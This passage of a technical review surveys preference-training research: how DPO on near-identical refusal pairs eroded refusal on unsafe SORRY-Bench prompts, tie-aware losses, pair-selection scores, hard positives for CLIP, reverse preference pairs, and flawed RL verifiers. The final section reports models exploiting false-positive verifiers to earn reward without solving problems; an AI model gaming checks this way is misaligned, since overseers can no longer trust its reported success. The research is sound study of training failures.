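In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, training on 85% of the prompts and keeping the rest for testing. Most pairs contained two refusals. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it won; otherwise, the reward model picked the winner.

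According to the judge's labels, no pair in this data favored compliance over refusal. Yet DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. After DPO, some prompts that had first produced two refusals produced a compliant answer.

Picking the winner at random had much the same effect, so the reward model's preferences among refusals weren't the cause. In theory, random labels cancel out if each wording is chosen and rejected often enough. But sampled refusals are longer and more varied than our two examples, so the same text will seldom be both chosen and rejected for one prompt.

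False negatives aren't the whole explanation either, because refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of compliant answers, where the rejected answers were truly bad. Imitation of the chosen answers, which also complied, doesn't seem to explain the drop, because those answers became less likely too. Like the pairs of refusals, these pairs each contain two similar responses.

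### Filtering by CHES score

If similar pairs cause the damage, removing them should prevent it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, whose responses were least similar in the model's hidden states. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss, which rewards the chosen response directly, also kept refusal rates from falling, but filtering raised them more.

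The filter has to be strict. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when more were kept. Training on fewer pairs might explain a smaller fall in refusal rates, but not a rise. The filter probably worked in part by changing the mix of pairs, because pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest scores. The judge had already labeled every answer, so a developer could use those labels to find such pairs without computing hidden states.

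Using different responses also solved the problem. SORRY-Bench comes with answers from many different models, which people labeled as refusals or compliance. When Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of these answers, refusal rates didn't fall and the chosen responses became more likely.

CHES filtering did less well on general chat data. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied it to UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3-8B. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

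| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, selected by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, selected by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 4.25% | 8.45% |

Both remedies that had protected refusals led to worse general chat than plain DPO. One likely reason is that displacement on UltraFeedback is mostly benign, so preventing it helps little and leaves less data to train on. Another is that a filter using the unnormalized score also removes pairs that favor short answers. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback often have a longer rejected response.

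### Adding ties to translation and summarization data

In their paper on ties, Chen and colleagues built tied pairs deliberately, whereas the ties in the refusal experiment arose by chance during sampling. They had BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times, and scored each translation against a human reference with BLEURT, an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed the clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as chosen. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. A French-to-English set had about 800 of each.

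For summarization, they started with human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on all the comparisons. For each post, they then treated the pair with the smallest reward margin under that model as tied. These ties, about 15% of the data, are therefore pairs that the model scored closely, and people may have had a clear favorite in some of them.

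Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones lowered DPO's scores on all three tasks. It also kept the trained model closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. But DPO with ties scored lower at nearly every level of KL divergence, so staying closer to the reference model doesn't alone explain the lower scores.

During training, the average reward margin on tied pairs barely moved. This is consistent with the result that a single label has no finite optimum, because that result assumed a separate parameter for each response, while here each model trained on thousands of pairs with no rule for telling winners from losers. The ties also slowed learning on the clear pairs, whose margins grew much less than they did without ties.

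### Losses that model a tie

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two models that allow for ties. The Rao–Kupper model assumes that a judge can't detect a difference in reward below some threshold $\alpha$. With $m$ as the reward margin, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$ and loses with probability $\sigma(-m-\alpha)$. What remains is the probability of a tie:

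$$p_{\text{tie}} = 1 - \sigma(m-\alpha) - \sigma(-m-\alpha) = (e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha).$$

The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad p_{\text{tie}} = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,p_{\text{win}}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. With $\nu = 1$, the Davidson formulas simplify to $p_{\text{win}} = \sigma(m/2)^2$ and $p_{\text{tie}} = 2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$. Two independent judges would give the same probabilities if each judge used half the margin and any disagreement counted as a tie.

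For either model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}[\log p_{\text{win}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{tied}}[\log p_{\text{tie}}].$$

Leaving out constants, the Rao–Kupper version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RK}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}[\log\sigma(m-\alpha)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{tied}}[\log\sigma(m-\alpha)+\log\sigma(-m-\alpha)],$$

and the Davidson version with $\nu=1$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{clear}}[2\log\sigma(m/2)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{tied}}[\log\sigma(m/2)+\log\sigma(-m/2)].$$

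In both losses, the term for tied pairs is smallest when the margin is zero. Suppose training has pushed the margin between our two refusals to 2. DPO would keep pushing them apart with a weight of 0.12. If a developer labels them as a tie, the Rao–Kupper loss pulls them together with a weight of 0.67, and the Davidson loss does so with a weight of 0.23.

With these losses, adding ties no longer hurt. The models did about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and they drifted less from the reference model. Chen and colleagues also measured reward margins on Chinese-to-English pairs that the models had not seen. These are the results at $\beta = 0.1$:

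| Training | Clear pairs: mean | Clear pairs: standard deviation | Tied pairs: mean | Tied pairs: standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the model trained only on clear pairs gave most unseen ties a preference probability close to 0 or 1, although the two answers in each tie had nearly equal BLEURT scores. Discarding ties therefore doesn't teach a model to treat equally good answers alike.

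However, adding ties didn't raise the best task scores above what DPO reached without them. Two translations with tied BLEURT scores can also be equally bad. And the scores and drift results don't show how often a trained model would still produce the losing translation of a tied pair.

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves ties out of the loss. It arranges several responses to one prompt in a graph, with edges from better responses to worse ones. Tied responses share a layer and have no edge between them, so the loss doesn't push them apart directly. The method improved results on reasoning and programming tasks. But nothing in the loss pulls tied responses back together, and the first row of the table suggests that training on other pairs can drive them apart.

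### Small differences in text, large differences in quality

All of this counts against pairs that are close in quality. Near-target negatives are supposed to be close in most respects and far apart in quality, and Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tried to measure that combination. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

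Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair's score is high when a large gain in quality comes with few other changes.

Huang and Goyal built preference datasets in several ways from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained small models on them. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval for two of the models:

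| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 12.57% | 14.15% |
| Best and worst of five responses from the model being trained | 22.36% | 22.80% |
| One response from each of two other models, labeled by a reward model | 14.13% | 20.01% |
| The same responses, with the stronger model's always chosen | 13.26% | 10.31% |

The average DCRM and the win rates both fall from each dataset to the next. The datasets also differ in other ways, because the best of five responses is usually better than a single response. Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in win rate. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward difference alone, −0.51 for the edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability.

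Huang and Goyal then used the score to choose pairs from existing responses. With five responses from Llama-3.2 to each prompt, choosing the pair with the highest DCRM raised the win rate from 22.80% to 24.77%. For Llama-2 the win rate barely rose, from 22.36% to 22.41%, perhaps because its responses were already similar. Closeness helped only when the responses still differed in quality. When Huang and Goyal removed the reward difference from the score and chose the closest pairs, Llama-2 reached only 14.81%.

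Even the "close" pairs differed far more than those in our running example. After selection, the average edit distance for Llama-3.2 was still 356 tokens, down from 434. The result therefore supports removing some irrelevant differences from long answers, but not training on near-copies.

The formula can also favor near-ties. If we count words as tokens, and our two refusals are equally likely under the reference model and differ in reward by only 0.001, their score is about 0.00006. A pair with the average values for Llama-2's own responses (a reward difference of 0.028, an edit distance of 427 and a log-probability difference of 32) scores about 0.000015. The refusals would rank higher because their denominator is so small, even though a model could learn almost nothing from them. Requiring a minimum reward difference would prevent this.

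### How much the rejected response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that most of the benefit comes from the chosen response. They ranked responses to each prompt with a reward model and sorted them into five tiers, from best to worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs that combined different tiers. These are the results for UltraFeedback prompts, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval:

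| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval | GSM8K (arithmetic) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |

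Making the chosen response worse lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 10.7 points, while making the rejected response better lowered it by at most 2.9. Training on pairs that reject a response from the second-highest tier still raised the win rate by 20.9 points, even though these pairs are the most likely to contain false negatives.

Pan and colleagues found no consistent trend as the rejected response improved. But the model trained on best-versus-high pairs did worse than the one trained on best-versus-worst pairs on all five benchmarks. With a second set of prompts, from Open Assistant, it did worse on four and equally well on one. Training on pairs that reject good answers seems to have made the model slightly worse.

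The team also varied the difference in reward while keeping the chosen responses the same. Widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. In a set with weaker chosen responses, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8 points.

Their theory explains why the quality of the rejected response can matter so little. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

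$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The effect on a response depends only on the ratio of its frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. If "I won't assist with this" makes up 2% of each, the ratio is 1, and the loss does not specifically raise or lower its probability. If it makes up 2% of the chosen responses but 4% of the rejected ones, the ratio is one half, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its probability is multiplied by $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, before the probabilities are rescaled. A good answer can therefore appear among the rejected responses without harm if it appears equally often among the chosen ones.

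In another comparison, Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as chosen and sampled the rejected ones from the model as it trained. The win rate was 37.6%, against 35.8% for plain supervised training on the same chosen responses. Supervised training comes this close only when the chosen responses are very good. When Pang and colleagues did supervised training on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%.

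### Pairs that models find difficult

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, sorted pairs by how hard they are to learn. They split a dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with new splits until every pair had three measurements, and called a pair difficult if its average loss was high. Different models learned the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty seems to be largely a property of the pair.

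Training on only the easier pairs improved results for all four models tested, on two datasets. With the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. But Mistral's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 30.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.5%, partly because many of the discarded pairs were about mathematics and partly because the model stopped using the required answer format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half brought the score back to 28.6%.

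Gao and colleagues tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabeled by swapping the labels on the hardest 40%. This didn't help, and they concluded that the pairs were too hard for the models. But it is also what one would expect if many of those pairs were ties, since swapping the labels on our two refusals just marks the other good answer as rejected. Ties would also look difficult. If the label is random and a model predicts a margin of $m$, the expected loss is

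$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m),$$

which is never below 0.69, the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

Another experiment does support the claim about capacity. On a cleaner dataset of 7,000 pairs, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A larger model can't learn more from a true tie, so some of the difficult pairs must contain differences that small models miss. This evidence is thin, though, because it comes from curves fitted to ten runs per model size.

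Pang and colleagues only partly reproduced the benefit of dropping difficult pairs. In their tests, Gao and colleagues' method raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.77% with DPO to 30.43%, but lowered the length-controlled rate from 9.37% to 8.85%. Most of the raw gain was probably due to longer answers. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer answers.

### Whether these results conflict

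As *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, several research groups have blamed similar pairs for displacement while using different measures of similarity. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from these measures:

| What is close | Measure | Effect of closer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Edit distance | Better chat results if a quality difference remains; no reliable link to displacement |
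| Hidden states | CHES score | The chosen response loses more probability |
| Likelihood | Difference in log-probability | Better chat results if a quality difference remains |
| Quality | Difference in rating or reward | Less learning, and often worse results |

Two responses can be close by one measure and far apart by another. In UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with smaller rating differences tended to be farther apart in an embedding model's representation. They call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is at fault, but two good answers to an open question can easily take different approaches. *ComPO* (2025) treats pairs with similar likelihoods as noisy and trains on them with a separate method, whereas DCRM favors such pairs if the responses differ enough in quality.

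This view fits most of the findings. Pairs of refusals are close in quality and often in their hidden states, and training on them did the most harm. A correct program and a version with one wrong function name are close in wording but far apart in quality, the kind of pair DCRM favors. Huang and Goyal's test without the reward difference agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for ties.

The finding that the quality difference hardly matters is also less surprising because Pan and colleagues never tested a tie. If their reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer the chosen response 79% of the time even at their smallest average difference, 1.34.

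Pang and colleagues tested ties directly by training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same score. Llama-3-8B's raw win rate fell from 10.19% before training to 6.34% with high-scoring ties and 7.58% with low-scoring ties. Mistral-7B's rose slightly, from 1.24% to 2.42% with high-scoring ties and 1.93% with low-scoring ties. The results were similar whether the rejected responses were good or bad, which again suggests that the lack of a quality gap between the two responses matters more than the rejection of a good answer.

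Some disagreement remains over how much the rejected response matters. Huang and Goyal saw a gain of about two points when they re-paired Llama-3.2's own responses. Better chosen responses can't explain this gain, at least by the reward model's scores, because the original pairs already used the highest-scoring response. Cai and colleagues also found sizeable effects in coding experiments that changed only the rejected programs. Huang and Goyal saw a larger gain, from 20.01% to 24.53%, with responses from two other models, but the chosen responses may also have improved in that case because the new pairs came from a larger pool.

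Close pairs may also be more useful with a different loss. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on most of UltraFeedback, then fine-tuned it with supervised learning on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest rating differences. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.37% with plain DPO to 14.42%, but the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Supervised learning doesn't directly lower the probability of the rejected response, so it doesn't depend on whether that response was acceptable.

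No published study appears to have repeated the refusal or tie experiments on models released in 2026. Pang and colleagues used Llama-3, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5, which date from 2023 and 2024. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests its alternative to DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the Reddit summaries that Chen and colleagues used. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that newer and larger models may be able to learn from finer differences, but greater capacity does not make either of two equally good refusals preferable.

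## Experiments in which one-sided rejection taught too broad a rule

Correct labels can also teach a false rule. If every altered caption in the training data is wrong, a model can lower its loss by rejecting all altered captions, and no example will contradict that rule. The data lacks hard positives, which are correct examples with a small change that leaves them correct, such as a word replaced by its synonym. The same problem can arise in language models when a response format appears only among rejected answers, or when a certain kind of question is always paired with a refusal.

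### Altered captions that stay correct

CLIP scores how well a caption matches an image, but it often misses small changes to the caption. For a photograph of brown grass, it scored "blue grass" at 0.240 and "brown grass" at 0.236. Several research groups tried to fix this by fine-tuning CLIP on hard negatives, which were captions altered so that they no longer fit the image. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects CLIP's scores for altered captions that are still right, such as "chestnut grass".

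The researchers took two benchmarks that already paired each correct caption with a hard negative, and added a hard positive to each pair. In 27,443 cases they replaced a word or phrase, using handwritten substitutes for 14 relations and 24 attributes. For example, the caption "cutting board next to pan" already had the hard negative "cutting board far from pan", and they added the hard positive "cutting board near pan". In another 28,748 cases they swapped phrases. "The crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat", while the hard negative attached the adjectives to the wrong nouns.

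Let $s(c)$, $s(n)$ and $s(p)$ be a model's scores for the original caption, the hard negative and the hard positive. Earlier benchmarks measured how often $s(c) > s(n)$. Kamath and colleagues added a stricter measure, augmented accuracy, which requires both correct captions to beat the wrong one:

$$\text{augmented accuracy} = P\big(s(c) > s(n)\ \text{and}\ s(p) > s(n)\big).$$

They also measured brittleness, the share of cases in which the wrong caption lands between the two correct ones:

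$$\text{brittleness} = P\big(s(c) > s(n) > s(p)\big) + P\big(s(p) > s(n) > s(c)\big).$$

Random scores would give an accuracy of 50% on the old measure, and 33.3% for both augmented accuracy and brittleness. The table compares CLIP with two earlier models fine-tuned on hard negatives, DAC-LLM and NegCLIP, and with three models that Kamath and colleagues trained themselves:

| Model | Replaced words: old accuracy | Augmented | Brittleness | Swapped phrases: old accuracy | Augmented | Brittleness |
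|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard positives only | 58.5 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 64.1 | 51.2 | 25.0 |
| Both | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

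The old benchmarks, which lacked hard positives, greatly overstated the gain from training on hard negatives. On replaced words, DAC-LLM seemed to beat CLIP by 26 points, but adding hard positives lowered its accuracy by 38.7 points and cut its lead to 2.1. Seven earlier models dropped by an average of 24.4 points on replaced words and 12.5 on swaps, compared with 14.9 and 10.9 for CLIP. The training still helped somewhat, since five of the seven beat CLIP on augmented accuracy for replaced words and six did for swaps.

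### Learning to detect an alteration

Kamath and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, in which every altered caption was wrong. The model could therefore succeed by giving high scores to captions that roughly match the image and look unaltered, without working out whether an alteration had changed the meaning.

DAC-LLM's scores fit this explanation. On the replaced-word set, its average score was 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for hard negatives and 0.131 for hard positives, so it scored captions with a harmless synonym slightly lower than captions with a real error. CLIP's averages, in the same order, were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. Fine-tuning also lowered the score of the original captions, much as DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response while the margin grows.

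The explanation also makes a prediction that the published figures can test. A model that detects alterations should often rank the original above the wrong caption and the hard positive below it, but rarely the other way round. Apart from exact ties in score, the drop from old to augmented accuracy is the share of cases with the first order. Subtracting it from brittleness gives the share with the second order:

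| Model | Replaced words: only the original beats the wrong caption | Replaced words: only the hard positive does | Swaps: only the original | Swaps: only the hard positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 14.9 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| DAC-LLM | 38.7 | 1.4 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Hard negatives only | 18.2 | 2.8 | 13.8 | 11.3 |
| Both | 11.0 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 10.8 |

The prediction clearly holds for replaced words, but the two errors are about equally common for swaps, even in the models trained on hard negatives. This may be because a swap such as "the open door and the crouched cat" reads as naturally as the original, so nothing marks it as altered. Some replacements are awkward, such as "white horse within field", so part of the penalty may be for unusual wording. But the wording was the same for every model, and the imbalance became much larger after training on hard negatives.

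### What hard positives repaired

Kamath and colleagues tested whether hard positives could correct the rule. They had a language model rewrite 591,753 captions without changing their meaning, then trained CLIP on these rewrites together with one hard negative per caption. On replaced words, brittleness fell from 21.0% with hard negatives alone to 16.9%, and augmented accuracy rose from 55.7% to 58.0%. The improvement on swaps was smaller, and people still did far better than the model on both sets.

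A model trained only on hard positives learned the opposite wrong rule, that alterations never matter. It was worse than CLIP had been at spotting wrong captions with replaced words. Training needs both kinds of example because the model has to learn which alterations change the meaning.

The fix also transferred poorly between kinds of alteration. When all the altered training captions had replaced words, augmented accuracy was 59.0% on replaced words but 55.6% on swaps, and brittleness on swaps was 26.5%, higher than CLIP's. Training only with swaps gave 61.9% on swaps and 51.6% on replaced words. So a developer can't expect one type of hard positive to teach a model to accept every kind of acceptable variation.

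Ordinary paraphrases, which differ from the caption in many ways at once, were not a reliable substitute. Adding them to an earlier model's hard negatives reduced brittleness on replaced words from 39.9% to 29.8% but hardly changed augmented accuracy. On swaps, augmented accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.4%. Kamath and colleagues write that the paraphrases significantly increased oversensitivity, but brittleness rose only on swaps.

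### Later work on CLIP

Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found the same pattern on other benchmarks. In SugarCrepe, a model must score a correct caption above a similar wrong one. SugarCrepe++ adds a second correct caption with different wording, such as "a cat being chased by a dog" for "a dog chasing a cat", and both must score above the wrong one. On the word-replacement part of each benchmark, DAC-LLM raised CLIP's score from 80.0% to 89.4% on SugarCrepe but lowered it from 69.5% to 53.7% on SugarCrepe++. NegCLIP scored 70.5% on SugarCrepe++, slightly better than CLIP, so the damage depends on how developers make and use the negatives.

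Peleg and colleagues then built up their own method one step at a time. They joined two unrelated images and made a hard negative by swapping a word between their captions. Adding these negatives to training raised the SugarCrepe score for replaced words from 81.9% to 83.8% but lowered the SugarCrepe++ score from 69.8% to 68.7%. When they also added several correct captions for each joined image, the SugarCrepe++ score rose to 74.2%.

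Those extra positives reduced the model's success at finding the right caption for an ordinary photograph from 73.9% to 61.3%. It recovered only when Peleg and colleagues alternated their method with standard CLIP training. The added captions often described different details of the same image, so they didn't give the model precise evidence about which small changes are harmless.

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, trained SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, without specially made hard negatives. They split each caption into short phrases such as "a red couch" and trained the model to match every phrase with its image, using phrases from other captions as negatives. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised the SugarCrepe++ score for replaced words from 73.5% to 79.7% and the SugarCrepe score from 85.6% to 88.3%. Accuracy at classifying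 photographs of single objects fell from 75.9% to 73.5%. Short phrases seem to make the ordinary negatives more informative, because detecting a couch and something red in a picture isn't enough to match "a red couch" reliably.

### Choosing the same response under another prompt

Boundary failures, such as an answer with three bullet points when the prompt asked for two, carry the same risk for language models. Wang and colleagues designed Bidirectional Preference Synthesis to prevent models from learning to reject such an answer on prompts it would suit. The method keeps the usual pair, in which a corrected response is preferred to the boundary failure. It then adds a pair with the same two responses and the preference reversed, under a prompt that the boundary failure does satisfy.

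The experiment began with 2,000 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, answered each prompt three times. When an answer was a near miss, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, described what was wrong, and the small model rewrote the answer. Keeping only the rewrites that met every requirement left 1,443 ordinary pairs, called forward pairs.

The reverse pairs had to pass stricter filters. Gemini first summarized what the near miss had accomplished and excluded answers that were false, unsafe, incoherent or incomplete. It then wrote a new prompt that asked for the language, format and content the answer had. It could not simply delete the violated requirements, because the corrected response might then satisfy the prompt too. In a final check, Gemini rejected a pair if the prompt gave away the answer, if both responses satisfied the prompt, or if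 the preference was unclear. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

Three people also judged each of 200 held-out examples without knowing which response was the near miss. By majority vote, they agreed with the intended preference in 99.0% of cases and found 91.0% of the new prompts natural.

### How far the rejection had spread

Wang and colleagues trained one model on the forward pairs and another on both kinds, then tested them on 146 new examples. They computed the DPO reward margin per token under each prompt and checked whether it favored the right response:

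| Training data | Original prompt: correct order | New prompt: correct order | New prompt: average margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forward pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% | −0.349 |
| Forward pairs and 282 duplicates | 99.3% | 6.8% | −0.334 |
| Forward pairs and mechanically reversed pairs | 95.9% | 32.9% | −0.057 |
| Forward and matched reverse pairs | 100.0% | 62.3% | 0.011 |

When trained on forward pairs alone, the model shifted toward the corrected response under almost all prompts, including those where that response was wrong. Adding the matched reverse pairs raised the share of correct rankings from 6.8% to 62.3%. Three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, as did a second test for which another company's model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the new prompts.

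DPO margins measure change from the reference model, so 6.8% doesn't mean that the model would write the wrong response 93.2% of the time. The average margin of 0.011 means that the reverse pairs mostly stopped the spread, since the model's relative odds for the two responses under the new prompts stayed, on average, close to where they had started.

The duplicated pairs rule out the amount of data as an explanation. In the mechanically reversed pairs, a procedure changed the violated requirements in the original prompt regardless of what the near miss had achieved. Training on these pairs removed most of the average shift, but the model ranked only a third of the examples correctly, so much of the further gain seems to depend on prompts that fit the response.

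The rejection spread most when the near miss had broken a rule about format or structure. The model trained on forward pairs ranked only 2.2% of those 91 examples correctly under the new prompt. When the near miss had answered a different question, the model ranked 60.0% correctly, though there were only ten such examples. A new prompt that asks for three bullets instead of two gives the model much less evidence that the old rejection no longer applies than a prompt about a different subject does.

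In a separate experiment with function calls, where the model fills in the arguments of a software command, a model trained on forward pairs alone gave the right order in 75.9% of cases under the new prompt. Adding reverse pairs raised this to 82.4%. The damage from one-sided rejection therefore varies considerably by task.

### Effects over several turns

The spread could matter in a long conversation, where a format that was wrong in one turn may be right in another. Wang and colleagues used Multi-IF, which tests how well a model follows instructions over three turns in eight languages, and IFBench, which tests single prompts. They also tried shuffled reverse pairs, which kept the responses and labels but attached each pair to another example's prompt:

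| Training data | IFBench | Multi-IF, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 33.63 | 85.72 | 78.07 | 69.45 |
| Forward pairs | 34.39 | 87.21 | 75.78 | 66.14 |
| With shuffled reverse pairs | 33.16 | 87.57 | 77.44 | 68.32 |
| With mechanically reversed pairs | 32.61 | 86.89 | 77.94 | 69.26 |
| With matched reverse pairs | 35.46 | 87.93 | 79.15 | 70.48 |

Forward pairs improved the first turn but made the second and third worse. Matched reverse pairs improved all three turns, and their advantage over forward pairs grew from 0.7 points in the first turn to 4.3 in the third.

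Shuffled pairs, whose prompts didn't match their responses, recovered half of that third-turn difference. Part of the benefit probably comes from limiting how hard training pushes any response down. With forward pairs alone, even the chosen responses eventually became less likely than before training, while with matched reverse pairs they became more likely. But only the matched pairs also improved IFBench, and that score fell to 32.82 when the number of reverse pairs was raised from about 20% to 30% of the number of forward pairs.

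Some of the trouble with the model trained on forward pairs may come from long answers rather than rejected formats. It wrote an average of 5,920 tokens per IFBench answer, compared with 1,584 before training and 2,565 after training on matched reverse pairs. The size of the gains is also uncertain. On IFEval, another test of instruction following, the model trained on matched pairs led by 2.9 points in the main run but by only 1.0 on average over three runs.

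### Verifiers that always reject the same kind of answer

The near misses above were rightly rejected, but a verifier can also reject a whole class of correct answers, as many math checkers do with unfamiliar notation. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such systematic errors with random ones. They used reinforcement learning to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because a program can always find the true answer to these problems, they could introduce chosen errors into the verifier and still track the models' real accuracy.

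They use three terms for the possible outcomes. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stops well short of that level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives accuracy on new problems after 500 training steps:

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
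| Perfect verifier | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with displayed equations | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without displayed equations | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

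The false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected displayed equations, for example, the models stopped writing them and then learned the arithmetic from answers in other formats. Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false negatives behave much like random noise, although OLMo was still about 9 to 14 points behind after two of the three false-negative treatments.

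False positives did more damage because a model could earn the reward without solving the problem. Whether accuracy reached a plateau or collapsed depended on the behavior that came with the rewarded pattern. Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

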